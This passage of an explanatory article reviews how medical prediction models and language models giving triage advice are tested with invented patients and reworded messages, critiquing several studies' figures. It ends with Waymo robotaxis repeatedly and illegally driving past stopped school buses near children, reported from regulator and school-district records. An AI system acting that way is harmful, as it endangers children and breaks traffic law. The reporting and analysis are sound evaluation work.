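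The main models were trained on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records. The data set covers 21,139 stays, of which 13.2% ended in death, and includes 17 measurements over the first 48 hours of each stay. The first model is an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence step by step, in this case hour by hour. The second, a channel-wise LSTM, processes each measurement separately before combining them. The third, a logistic regression, uses 714 summary figures such as averages and minimums.

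The researchers set aside 15% of the stays for testing, about 3,170 stays with some 420 deaths. A set this size contains few examples of any one kind of emergency.

### How the researchers built the patients

The invented patients were based on five real patients who had survived and whose records looked healthy. A program varied one vital sign by stepping through its range one unit at a time. At each step, it replaced the original readings with 48 random hourly values around that level and left the other measurements unchanged. For systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two pressure readings), this produced 350 patients from each starting record.

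Other patients had two altered signs, or six: both blood pressures, blood sugar, breathing rate, heart rate and temperature. In the six-sign cases, the values were either all dangerously high or all dangerously low. These cases make up 126,950 of the 177,507 invented patients. Another 970 have altered scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates eye opening from 1 to 4, speech from 1 to 5 and movement from 1 to 6. A total of 15 means the patient is fully conscious, and 8 or less means a severe injury.

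The last 12 patients get worse over time. The researchers produced them by gradient ascent, the method DeepXplore used to alter road images. Let y be the LSTM's predicted risk and xᵢ one of the measurements. The program repeatedly replaces xᵢ with

xᵢ + α · ∂y/∂xᵢ,

where α sets the size of the step. In one case, 218 steps raised a patient's breathing rate from 20 to 42 breaths a minute.

This search follows the changes that the LSTM responds to most. If the network ignores a vital sign, the gradient for that sign is close to zero and the search barely changes it, so the method is poorly suited to finding blind spots. The results also suggest that the program stopped once the risk reached the alarm threshold. Pias's dissertation, *Methodologies for Systematic Evaluation and Targeted Mitigation of Deficiencies* (2025), lists the risks that three copies of the LSTM gave to the nine patients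 with one worsening sign. For every patient, the highest of the three is 0.22 or 0.23, so close to the threshold of 0.22 that detection rates for these patients mean little.

### The doctors and the alarm threshold

Two doctors who co-authored the study estimated the risk of death for six patients with altered vital signs and the 12 who got worse. The researchers used published ranges for vital signs to label the other 177,489.

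One patient had a blood pressure of 52/48, a heart rate of 21 and an oxygen saturation of 34%. The doctors estimated the risk of death at 75% and 95%, while the LSTM predicted 8%. The doctors sometimes disagreed. For a patient with a falling temperature, one estimated 90% and the other 40%.

To set the threshold, the researchers adjusted each model's outputs on validation data to match the observed death rates. They then tried every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and kept the three with the best F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of deaths that trigger one. From these they chose the threshold with the best average accuracy across deaths and survivals, and averaged the result over three trained copies. An alarm at 0.22 therefore means that the predicted risk of death is well above the average of 13%, but not that death is more likely than survival.

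### What the models missed

The table gives the share of correct answers. The single-sign tests also include normal values, which should not trigger an alarm, so a model that never raised one would still get some answers right. The second column gives the score of such a model, calculated from the ranges that the researchers called critical.

| Altered measurement | No alarms at all | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM | Logistic regression |
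|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 13% | 64.7% | 13.0% | 59.0% |
| Temperature | 23% | 59.0% | 23.1% | 46.2% |
| Diastolic pressure | 24% | 23.6% | 23.6% | 23.6% |
| Systolic pressure | 25% | 35.2% | 30.0% | 25.4% |
| Oxygen saturation | 11% | 10.9% | 10.9% | 38.6% |
| Blood sugar | about 33% | 33.6% | 33.6% | 33.6% |
| Six signs, all high | 0% | 22.5% | 40.1% | 0.15% |
| Six signs, all low | 0% | 68.8% | 98.4% | 12.3% |
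| Coma scale | – | 33.3% | 33.3% | 100% |

Pias and colleagues report that the channel-wise LSTM averaged 22.4% over the six single-sign tests. A model that never raised an alarm would have averaged nearly 22%, so the score doesn't mean that the LSTM caught about a fifth of the emergencies. No level of blood sugar or diastolic pressure (the lower of the two blood pressure readings) appears to have made any model raise an alarm.

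The logistic regression failed on patients with six high values because it multiplies each input by a fixed weight. Its predicted risk can therefore only rise or only fall as a vital sign increases, although both very high and very low values are dangerous. Thirteen of the 17 measurements had negative weights, and the predicted risk fell for every patient with six high values. The fixed weights were an advantage on the coma scale, where a lower score is always worse.

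The two networks broke an obvious directional relation on that scale. The channel-wise LSTM gave a risk of 0.58 for a patient who opens her eyes, talks normally and shows only a weak, abnormal movement. When the researchers removed the movement, the predicted risk fell to 0.01.

The study's main figure, that models fail to recognise 66% of injuries, seems to come from the coma-scale tests, where both networks were right a third of the time. It excludes the logistic regression, which classified every case correctly. Averaged over all three models, the share missed would be 44%. Virginia Tech's press release, *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations*, presented the 66% as the share of critical injuries in hospitals that go unnoticed. The tests cannot support that claim, because the invented patients were not sampled in the proportions in which real patients arrive.

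### What the ordinary scores showed

On validation data, the two networks reached an AUPRC of 0.56 to 0.57. This measure summarises what fraction of alarms are correct at each fraction of deaths detected, and random ranking would score about 0.13. Another team's LSTM, in *A Comprehensive Benchmark for COVID-19 Predictive Modeling Using Electronic Health Records* (2022), had an AUROC of about 0.84 on held-out MIMIC-III records. A hospital could not have learned from either figure that a network might ignore blood sugar.

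Ordinary test scores also did not reveal differences in how the models behaved. Pias and colleagues trained a transformer, a newer type of network, which scored about as well as the LSTM but responded more strongly to fast breathing and high systolic pressure. It still missed dangerously slow breathing and high temperatures.

### Rebalancing the data and adding medical rules

Survivors outnumber deaths by more than six to one, so a model can lower its average error by fitting mainly the survivors. The researchers tried three common remedies on the LSTM. SMOTE and AdaSyn add artificial death records made by blending real ones, and reweighting makes each death count about six times as much as a survival during training.

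Resampling or reweighting the training data did not make the models reliably recognize critical patients. With SMOTE, the LSTM still gave low risks to patients with very high breathing rates, temperatures or systolic pressures. AdaSyn improved its response to high systolic pressure but did poorly in the other tests. Reweighting improved results for low systolic pressure in a second database, eICU, but worsened them in MIMIC-III.

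The averages in the training data help explain this. Patients who died had a mean systolic pressure of 117, against 121 for survivors, and the mean temperatures differed by less than 0.1 °C. In most of the deaths, no single vital sign was extreme, so the model learns little about extremes from more records like them.

In his dissertation, Pias later built medical rules into the training. For each vital sign, he defined an expected risk

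u = a · z² + b,

where z is the number of standard deviations from the ideal value, and penalised the network by (ŷ − u)² for predicting a different risk ŷ. The share of patients with dangerously high blood sugar that the network detected rose by 27%. This is a weak test of the remedy, because the invented patients follow much the same rules as the penalty.

The penalty can also move predictions in the wrong direction. In the dissertation's worked example, a patient who died has a systolic pressure of 200, and the model correctly gives a high risk of 0.7. The expected risk from the formula is only 0.26, so the penalty lowers the prediction. Penalising only predictions below the expected risk would avoid this.

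### Patients who could not exist

Several of the measurements depend on each other. For example, diastolic pressure cannot exceed systolic pressure. The five starting patients had average systolic pressures of 106 to 122, so when the program raised their diastolic pressure to between 120 and 250 without changing the systolic value, almost all the resulting patients were impossible. These impossible patients make up about two thirds of the diastolic cases labelled critical.

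The records also include mean blood pressure as a separate input, which the program left unchanged, so even a patient with six dangerously low signs has a normal mean pressure, a normal oxygen saturation and a perfect coma score. The doctors judged only the six listed values, while the model received all 17 measurements, most of which were typical of a healthy person. Some of the coma-scale patients are just as odd, including one who converses normally but neither opens her eyes nor moves.

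Some of the limits are questionable too. The researchers called a diastolic pressure of 60 or below critical, but the average in MIMIC-III is 61, and three of the five supposedly healthy starting patients averaged about 56. A model that raised an alarm at that level would raise it for a large share of the patients who survive.

The same study tested models that predict five-year survival from cancer, but its labels for these tests are harder to defend. The researchers expected the models to raise an alarm for every breast cancer of grade 2 or higher (higher grades grow faster). In their own data, 81% of patients with grade 3 cancer and 79% of those with grade 4 survived five years, so a model is right to predict survival for most of these patients. The invented cases also included tumours of up to 986 millimetres, almost a metre.

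A model still should not give a low risk to a patient whose oxygen saturation reads 40%. Either the patient is in danger or the sensor has failed, and someone should check in both cases. Pias and colleagues suggest passing records through simple medical rules before they reach the model, so that catching obvious emergencies never depends on it. But the results are better evidence of how the models handle strange inputs than of how many real patients they would miss. A better test would change related measurements together, or search other hospitals' records for real patients with the same emergency.

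### A pilot study on heart disease

Most of the disputes above concern the labels that the invented patients needed. Metamorphic relations can be tested without labels. In *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, Wu, E and Chen (2026) proposed 12 relations for intensive care models. One is that the predicted risk of death must not fall when a patient is made ten years older. *DeVisE* (2025) makes comparable changes to vital signs to test language models that predict death in intensive care.

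Wu and colleagues have not yet run their 12 relations. They first tried five simpler ones on a public data set of 303 heart patients from Cleveland. They trained three models on 80% of the patients and tested them on the other 61. A pair broke one of the first four relations if the predicted risk fell by more than 0.01, and the fifth if the risk changed by 0.05 or more.

| Change to the patient | Required risk | Logistic regression | Random forest | Neural network |
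|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five years older | Not lower | 0% | 32.8% | 39.3% |
| Resting blood pressure up by 15 | Not lower | 67.2% | 31.1% | 49.2% |
| Cholesterol up by 30 | Not lower | 80.3% | 45.9% | 29.5% |
| ST depression up by 1 | Not lower | 86.9% | 77.0% | 77.0% |
| Sex swapped | The same | 86.9% | 63.9% | 27.9% |
| *AUROC* | | *0.871* | *0.900* | *0.849* |

With 61 patients, each AUROC has a margin of error of roughly 0.09, too large to tell which model ranks patients best. The violation rates have margins of error of up to about 13 percentage points.

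ST depression is a change in the heart's electrical trace that can indicate poor blood supply to the heart muscle. All three models usually lowered the predicted risk when ST depression increased. The logistic regression gives ST depression a single negative weight, so increasing it lowers the predicted risk for every patient. The pairs that passed are those in which the risk fell by 0.01 or less.

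Surprisingly, three different kinds of model learned the same wrong direction. This could be because the labels are reversed, so that 1 means healthy. The models would then be predicting health, and lowering the prediction for a patient with more ST depression would be correct. The paper does not confirm this, but it reports that 165 of 303 patients (54.5%) are positive, which a tester could compare with the number of diseased patients in the original Cleveland records.

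AUROC could not reveal such a mistake. If someone swaps the labels in both the training and test data, the retrained model reverses its ranking and AUROC stays the same. A relation based on medical knowledge does not depend on the labels, so it would expose the reversal.

### The sign error

Wu and colleagues also planted a bug, as in the mutant experiments described earlier. They made every resting blood pressure negative in both the training and test data, then retrained the models. AUROC changed by at most 0.007, and not at all for the logistic regression.

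This fault was nearly harmless, though they present it as one that AUROC missed. If a logistic regression uses a weight w for blood pressure x, the retrained version learns −w, and its predictions stay the same because (−w)(−x) = wx. The bug would matter if it affected only the training data or only the data used in the hospital, but the experiment did not test either case.

The relation did not find the bug either. Before each comparison, a plausibility filter removed any patient whose altered blood pressure fell outside 80 to 220. The bug had turned a pressure of 130, for example, into −130, and adding 15 gave −115. The filter rejected all 61 patients, so there were no pairs to compare. The paper records this as a violation rate of 0% and reports a shift of 31 to 67 percentage points from the original models. The lack of pairs exposed the error, but a one-line check that blood pressures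 are positive would also have exposed it, without a model or a relation.

### Must sex make no difference?

The fifth relation requires the predicted risk to stay nearly the same when the patient's sex changes. But sex is a real risk factor for heart disease, which men tend to develop earlier than women. A model that accounts for this breaks the relation but may be more accurate than one that satisfies it. The neural network's low violation rate of 27.9% is therefore not a reason to prefer it.

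Wu and colleagues treat the relation as a fairness check, like another of theirs that changes a patient's recorded race. Such a rule can be justified as a decision about how a hospital should treat people, but it is not a medical fact, so a violation does not prove that a prediction is wrong. Testers can look for unfairness more directly by comparing error rates for men and women, in line with the FDA's draft guidance on reporting results by patient group.

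No clinician has reviewed the five relations. For the intensive care list, the researchers plan to ask two or three doctors and drop or revise any relation with less than 80% agreement. With so few doctors, a relation passes only if all of them agree. The researchers also plan to check that each relation holds in real patient data. This check could remove some of the most useful relations.

### When treatment reverses the relation

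*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the best-known example, a model trained on pneumonia patients that had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real in the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment saved so many of them that they died less often than other patients.

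Like the surgical ink in the skin-lesion photographs, this pattern raises the held-out score. But if doctors relied on the model to decide whom to send home, they might withhold the treatment that had made these patients low-risk. The relation "adding asthma must not lower the risk" would expose this danger. However, that relation would fail a check against patient data, because asthma is associated with fewer deaths in the data.

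Whether the relation is valid depends on what the prediction is for. A lower predicted risk for patients with asthma may be correct as a forecast of what happens under normal care, but it is dangerous as a guide to who needs care. Testers have to decide which use they are testing for before they count violations.

The same problem affects the invented patients. Nurses and doctors would treat a blood sugar of 22 within minutes, so the records contain hardly any patients who stayed at that level for 48 hours. They mostly show what happens to people who were treated after their blood sugar fell. A model trained on these records may predict survival because the treatment usually works.

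### The Epic sepsis model in hospitals

Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model in 2018 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it. A widely cited evaluation from 2021 and several later ones found that it performed poorly outside the company's own tests. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the model's AUROC in outside evaluations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

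One suspected cause was that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model's predictions may partly have reflected that suspicion. A metamorphic test could check for this by removing the order from a record, leaving the patient's condition unchanged, and measuring how far the predicted risk falls. A large fall would suggest that the model gives little early warning.

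Epic replaced the model in 2022 with a version that each hospital system can adjust to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays in four US health systems. The new version did better than the old one at every site:

| | Old version | New version |
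|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second row uses thresholds at which each model detects 60% of sepsis cases. For the new version, this threshold ranged from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far more alarms or far fewer detections than it expected.

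Even at the site with an AUROC of 0.92, four out of five flagged patients did not develop sepsis. The model correctly left 96% of patients without sepsis unflagged there, but only 1.8% of patients had it. Among 10,000 patients, the model would catch about 108 of the 180 with sepsis and raise about 393 false alarms. The ratio is worse for predictions over the next 12 hours. Across the four sites, staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis in that time.

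The AUROC depends on whether one counts hospital stays or individual predictions. At the University of Michigan, it was 0.82 when Wong and colleagues counted each stay once, and 0.75 when they counted every 15-minute prediction and checked whether sepsis followed within four hours. They left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the model's scores for them. This excluded 30% of sepsis cases.

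By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic, and more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old one. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients. Their study did not measure whether the alerts reduced deaths.

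## Language models giving triage advice, tested with reworded messages

Hospital risk models work on numbers, so Wu and colleagues could write relations about a patient's age or blood pressure. But patients who write to a clinic or a chatbot use their own words, and two people may describe the same complaint very differently. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such differences change the advice large language models give. They reworded patients' messages and compared the answers of five models with those of ten physicians.

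The task was triage, or deciding what kind of care a patient needs. For each message, models and physicians answered yes or no to three questions. Should the patient manage the problem at home? Should the patient come in to be seen? Does the patient need a test, scan, referral or other medical resource?

The researchers built 6,232 scenarios, or versions, from 1,954 cases. The cases came from a Reddit forum for medical questions, messages from invented cancer patients, short clinical vignettes and medical exam questions. The models gave 226,191 responses. Physicians read 2,454 of the scenarios and supplied 7,356 annotations, three for each scenario with a few missing. No physician saw two versions of the same case.

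### How the messages changed

GPT-4o, one of the five models under test, reworded the messages. In one Reddit post, a 28-year-old woman writes that her arms sometimes hurt when she sneezes. Swapping the gender changes "28F" to "28M", and removing it leaves "28". The colourful version adds the word "really". The uncertain version replaces "Should I be worried?!" with a statement that she isn't sure whether she should be worried. The researchers changed the tone only in the Reddit posts and cancer messages, because the other sources contain no text written by a patient.

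The test is an invariance relation, since all three answers should stay the same. The researchers first removed cases that mention pregnancy, prostate cancer and similar terms, but a keyword list cannot find every case in which sex matters, so a changed answer after a gender swap is not always an error, as with the heart disease models. For example, stomach pain in a young woman may call for a pregnancy test even if she doesn't mention pregnancy.

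### Accuracy before and after

The correct answer to each question was the majority view of the three physicians who read the original version. Each model answered three times, and its majority answer was scored. On the original messages, GPT-4o scored 91.7%, the physicians 90.5%, Qwen2.5-32B 89.9%, Llama-3.3-70B 89.7%, DeepSeek-R1-32B 78.1% and MedGemma-27B 74.2%.

These scores are less impressive than they look, because a program that ignored the message and always gave the more common answer to each question would score about 84% to 85% and never break the relation. DeepSeek and MedGemma scored below that.

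The physicians' score is not independent either, because the majority vote of the same three physicians set the standard. Only an outvoted physician counts as wrong, so the group cannot score below 67%. A score of 90.5% means that the physicians split on about 28% of the questions and that two physicians agreed 81% of the time on average. Gourabathina and colleagues report 92.7% agreement, which is hard to reconcile with 81%.

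They put GPT-4o's drop under a colourful tone at 10.11 percentage points. The table compares the same two sources before and after the change.

| | Reddit, original | Reddit, colourful | Cancer, original | Cancer, colourful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 88.1% | 83.1% | 89.9% | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% | 79.8% | 90.8% | 80.5% |
| Llama | 86.1% | 80.8% | 91.4% | 87.0% |
| Qwen | 85.8% | 71.4% | 89.1% | 69.5% |
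| DeepSeek | 73.2% | 61.2% | 83.3% | 67.3% |
| MedGemma | 69.5% | 64.2% | 85.6% | 87.2% |

Llama lost about as many points as the physicians, and GPT-4o lost about twice as many. Some of the physicians' loss comes from the method, because those who read the colourful versions, unlike those who read the originals, had no vote in the correct answer. The cancer messages cover only 58 cases, so their figures are less certain.

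Most of the gender gap in MedGemma's accuracy seems to come from differences between the women's and men's cases. Its accuracy on whether the patient should come in was 8.5 points lower for women than for men, which the researchers describe as a disadvantage for female patients. If the stated gender caused the gap, swapping it should have reversed the gap, but MedGemma was still 5.5 points less accurate on the women's cases when the text described the patients as men.

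### When the physicians' majority did not change

Rewording can accidentally alter the medical content. In one cancer message, GPT-4o changed "difficulty swallowing" to "some difficulty swallowing", and four of the five models stopped recommending a visit and tests. Most of the physicians still recommended both, but "some difficulty" could describe a milder symptom, so the models may have reacted to more than tone.

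The study's most important control deals with this problem. For each question, the researchers kept only the cases in which the physicians' majority answer was the same for the original and reworded versions. This removed 9% to 27% of cases, depending on the question and the rewording. They then recalculated each model's accuracy on the original messages for the remaining cases. The table gives the change in accuracy on these cases, in percentage points, averaged over the four kinds of rewording.

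| | Self-care | Visit | Tests and referrals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 | +0.8 |
| MedGemma | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 | −1.3 |
| Llama | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 | −3.6 |
| Qwen | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek | −0.7 | −22.5 | −19.5 | −14.2 |

The paper's summary lists DeepSeek's change on visits as −12.5, but the detailed results for DeepSeek average −22.5. The overall figure of −14.2 is also consistent only with −22.5.

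Some rewordings changed the case enough to change the physicians' majority advice, but the control shows that this does not account for all of the models' loss of accuracy. With the control, GPT-4o's drop under a colourful tone shrinks from about 10 points to 5.4, while Qwen's shrinks only from about 16 points to 15. Qwen and Llama had almost the same accuracy on the original messages, so a developer who looked only at that score would not have known that Qwen was much more sensitive to wording.

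The reworded message may still differ slightly in meaning. If three physicians recommend a visit for the original and only two do for the reworded version, the majority is the same, but the case may have become less clear. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged yes-or-no answer does not prove that two versions are medically equivalent.

The physicians' +0.8 is also weak evidence that physicians are steadier than models. The researchers selected cases in which the physicians' majority was stable, so that majority is correct on both versions of every remaining case. A fairer comparison would use one group of physicians to select the cases and another to measure how much physicians' answers change. It would also need a second group to read the unaltered messages, because physicians sometimes disagree about the same text.

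The study used physicians' opinions of the original message as the correct answers, not records of what happened to patients. A model that recommends a useful test is marked wrong if two of the three physicians thought the test unnecessary. This matters for the study's other main finding, that most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did.

Accuracy can also stay almost the same when many answers change. If rewording 100 messages makes a model correct 9 wrong answers and get 10 right ones wrong, its accuracy falls by one point although 19 answers changed. MedGemma's small average loss in accuracy therefore doesn't show that its advice was stable. The violation rate would show whether it was, but that rate also needs correcting.

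### Random answers

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. The same message can therefore get a yes in one run and a no in the next. If a model says yes with probability p, two independent runs disagree with probability

2p(1 − p).

For p = 0.8, this is 0.32, so a tester who ran the original and the reworded message once each would see a violation rate of 32% even if the rewording had no effect.

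Taking the majority of three runs helps, but less than one might expect. The majority says yes with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896,

so two such majorities disagree on 2 × 0.896 × 0.104, or about 19%, of repeated pairs.

To correct for this, a tester can run both versions of each message at least twice. Let p be the probability of a yes for the original and q the probability for the reworded version. The violation rate V and the average repeat disagreement R are

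V = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

R = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q),

and subtracting gives

V − R = (p − q)².

The result is zero only if the rewording leaves the probability unchanged. Suppose it lowers the probability of a yes from 0.8 to 0.5. V is then 50% and R is 41%, so the result is 9 points. The probabilities are worth reporting too, because the formula squares the difference between them and a 30-point change appears as only 9 points. For many messages, the tester averages V and R over all of them before subtracting. The same formula works for majorities of three if p and q are the probabilities that most of the three answers are yes.

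Repeating only the original can give a misleading result. If the rewording raises the probability from 0.8 to 0.95, V is 23%, below the original's repeat disagreement of 32%. Subtracting would give −9 points, even though the rewording changed the probability.

Randomness is unlikely to explain the triage results. If rewording had no effect, random errors would be equally common in both versions of the messages. Four of the models also ran at a low temperature of 0.1. DeepSeek was set to choose the most likely word every time, and it still lost the most accuracy.

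The study does not report how often repeated runs disagreed, but the rate can be calculated from its three runs per scenario. When three runs split two to one, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so the rate of disagreement between two runs is two thirds of the share of scenarios with a split.

Zheng and colleagues note that differences in software and hardware can change a model's answers even when it always chooses the most likely word. The company that runs the model may also update it between two tests. Zheng and colleagues recommend repeated runs and statistical tests, and describe AgentAssay, a tool for AI agents that can return "inconclusive" as well as pass or fail.

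### MedPerturb, the earlier study

Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, had asked the same three questions about 800 patient descriptions. They tested GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a medical model called Palmyra-Med. They also concluded that models are more sensitive than people to changes in gender and style. However, the people were 36 medical students who agreed with each other only moderately.

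The style changes were cruder than in the later study. The instructions for a colourful message asked for exclamations such as "wow" and "woah", which few patients would write to a doctor. The review *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (2026) warns that such tests can be clinically unrealistic, for example when the test data are more complete than routine records.

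The measure of stability is also a problem. The team used mutual information, which is high when the answer to the original message predicts the answer to the reworded one. It depends on how varied the answers are as well as on how often they change:

| Answers to the original | Answers that change | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Half yes, half no | 10% | 0.37 |
| 5% yes | None | 0.20 |
| All no | None | 0 |

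A model that never changes its answer can score as less stable on this measure than a person who changes one answer in ten. The models in MedPerturb almost never recommended self-care and almost always recommended tests, so their low scores may partly reflect how little their answers varied.

MedPerturb also tested changes in format. GPT-4 turned exam cases into conversations between a doctor and a patient, then summarised the patient's replies. These changes affected the students more than the models. The students recommended more self-care and fewer tests after reading the conversations and summaries, possibly because some medical details had been lost. If so, the students were right to change their advice, and the models' stability was not a strength.

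### Which relations suit free text?

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 relations from 44 papers. Most require the output to stay the same. Every common type has exceptions that a tester has to look for:

| Change to the text | Required answer | When the relation fails |
|---|---|---|
| Replace words with synonyms | Same | The new word is stronger or weaker |
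| Add typing errors | Same | The error creates another word or dose |
| Add an irrelevant sentence | Same | The sentence turns out to be relevant |
| Reorder the answer options | Same option | One option refers to the others |
| Change the person's gender or race | Same | The trait matters medically |
| Add "not" | Different | The negation leaves the main point unchanged |

Zheng and colleagues describe the difficulty as choosing a metamorphic relation strong enough to catch failures but not so strong that it raises false alarms.

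As with the sine function, testers also need relations that require the output to change. In *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models*, Karanam and Bhargav (2026) tested a small, older model on about 200 reviews. When they replaced words with synonyms, the model's answer stayed the same for every review. But when they added a negation, its answer changed only 28.5% of the time. That figure is uncertain because they inserted the negations with a simple template, and some may not have reversed the review's meaning.

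A triage test could include such a relation. For example, adding "I can't breathe" to a message about a cough should never change the advice from a visit to self-care. The triage study used only changes meant to leave the advice the same.

Metamorphic tests of medical coding, which assigns standard diagnosis codes to a doctor's notes, used similar changes. According to Zheng and colleagues, Jaganathan and others added typing errors, removed words and varied acronyms to imitate common mistakes in clinical notes. They found that removing or changing demographic details could also make the predicted codes worse. Removing words is risky because a note without the word "diabetes" may no longer support the code for diabetes.

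### Do two answers mean the same?

A program can easily compare diagnosis codes or yes-or-no answers. Free-text advice is harder to compare, since "see a doctor today" and "book a same-day appointment" mean the same thing but share few words.

Cho and colleagues used a small language model that scores the similarity of two texts. The score had to be above 0.8 for relations that require the same meaning, and below 0.4 for relations that require a different meaning. They chose these limits by hand on trial data so that the test would keep 75% of the genuine errors. Similarity is a poor guide to safety, because "take this with aspirin" and "don't take this with aspirin" are nearly identical as texts.

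Some tasks allow a better comparison. Zheng and colleagues describe tests that compare results rather than wording. If a model writes database queries, the tester can run both queries and compare the data they return. If it is an agent that books flights, the tester can check whether both runs end with the same booking. For triage advice, the closest equivalent is to ask the model to choose from a fixed list of decisions, as the triage study did. This makes the comparison exact but doesn't test the explanation given to the patient.

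### When language models write and judge the tests

Language models are already used to write driving tests from traffic rules, and they are an obvious choice for rewording text. Cho and colleagues used simple programs for changes such as typing errors and the language model Hermes 2 for harder ones such as paraphrases. They then tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2 with 36 of their relations, on about 560,000 source and follow-up groups.

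The violation rate averaged 18% and ranged from 0% to 80% across the relations. The researchers checked 937 violations by hand and concluded that about 60% were genuine, but the sentence reporting this also calls 60% the false-positive rate, which would make the genuine share 40%. If the checked sample is representative, genuine violations occurred in about 11% of groups under the first reading and about 7% under the second.

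Judged against the labels, the model answered the original correctly but broke the relation in 11% of groups, so an ordinary test on the original would have missed the failure. In 26%, it answered the original wrongly but satisfied the relation, so checking the relation would have missed the error. The 80% figure comes from a relation that swaps two items in a sentence and expects the opposite relationship. It is less striking than it appears because the models had already misjudged the relationship in 87% of the original sentences.

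A model that writes the variants can change a message's meaning, as GPT-4o did with the swallowing problem. It may also produce wording that is unusually easy or hard for it to interpret. GPT-4o read its own rewrites in the triage study, so its result could be skewed in either direction. Repeating the test with variants written by a second model would show whether this matters.

A model that judges the answers makes errors of its own. Suppose the true violation rate is 4%, and the judge misses 10% of violations and wrongly reports 5% of the valid pairs. The reported rate is

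0.04 × 0.90 + 0.96 × 0.05 = 0.084.

More than half of the reported violations would be false. Testers can estimate both error rates by having people check a sample of pairs, including some the judge passed.

Zheng and colleagues recommend using models from different families to write, answer and judge the tests, because related models may make the same mistakes. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since models from different companies are trained on much of the same text.

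### Tests of newer models

All five models in the triage study date from 2024 or 2025 and are well behind the best models of late 2026. The results are evidence that a model can have good accuracy and still be sensitive to wording, but they cannot be used to predict how much rewording would change a current model's advice.

*Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* describes a broader test of 16 models, including OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, also from 2025. The test first gives each model unaltered medical exam questions, then alters only those that model answers correctly. A second part uses HealthBench, a collection of open-ended health scenarios written by 262 physicians.

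Retesting only the questions a model first answered correctly makes each failure easy to interpret, but it exaggerates the effect of rewording if the model's answers vary between attempts. A model that answers a question correctly 80% of the time will usually pass the first round, then fail 20% of retests even if the question is unchanged. Repeating the original questions would measure this failure rate.

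If a current model does fail, *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an essay on metamorphic testing of language models, suggests that developers change the model's instructions, filter its output or add other safeguards around it. For instance, a clinic could have a program convert each message into a standard list of symptoms before passing it to the model. The clinic would need to test the conversion as well, because it could omit the detail that made the case urgent.

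## Waymo robotaxis and stopped school buses

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis without human drivers in several US cities. In autumn 2025, its cars repeatedly and illegally drove past school buses that had stopped for children. Waymo updated the software that November. Most of the incidents known to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, happened after the update. This case involves a system already in public use, unlike the experiments described so far. The evidence comes from official filings, letters and bus cameras, but does not include Waymo's own test results for school buses.

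### How Waymo tests before release

In *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), Favarò and colleagues at Waymo describe the company's safety case, which covers the hardware, the driving software and daily operations. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads, where Waymo first drives with a person ready to take over.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano et al., 2022), also from Waymo, explains one part of this evidence. Engineers collect dangerous situations from human crash records, Waymo's own driving and expert knowledge. They simulate each situation with the driving software and then with a model of a human driver, and compare collisions and the risk of serious injury. The modelled driver is sober and always watching the danger, so it is a stricter standard than an average driver.

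Scanlon and colleagues (2022) used this model on 16 reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The modelled driver avoided 10 of them (62.5%) and Waymo's software avoided 12 (75%). A difference of two crashes is too small to show which is better in general.

These tests would not reveal that a car illegally passes stopped school buses, because they simulate conflicts that another road user starts and measure collisions and injuries. If no child steps into the road, an illegal pass involves no such conflict or collision. Waymo may well have had separate tests for school buses, but outsiders can't tell whether the cars passed inadequate tests or the relevant tests did not exist.

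### The incidents and the recall

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and continued along the other side past the extended stop arm (the folding stop sign on the side of the bus). NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the regulator thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

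The Atlanta incident prompted the school district in Austin, Texas (Austin ISD), to check its bus camera footage. Its bus drivers had reported nothing, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. In a 20 November letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), Austin ISD counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

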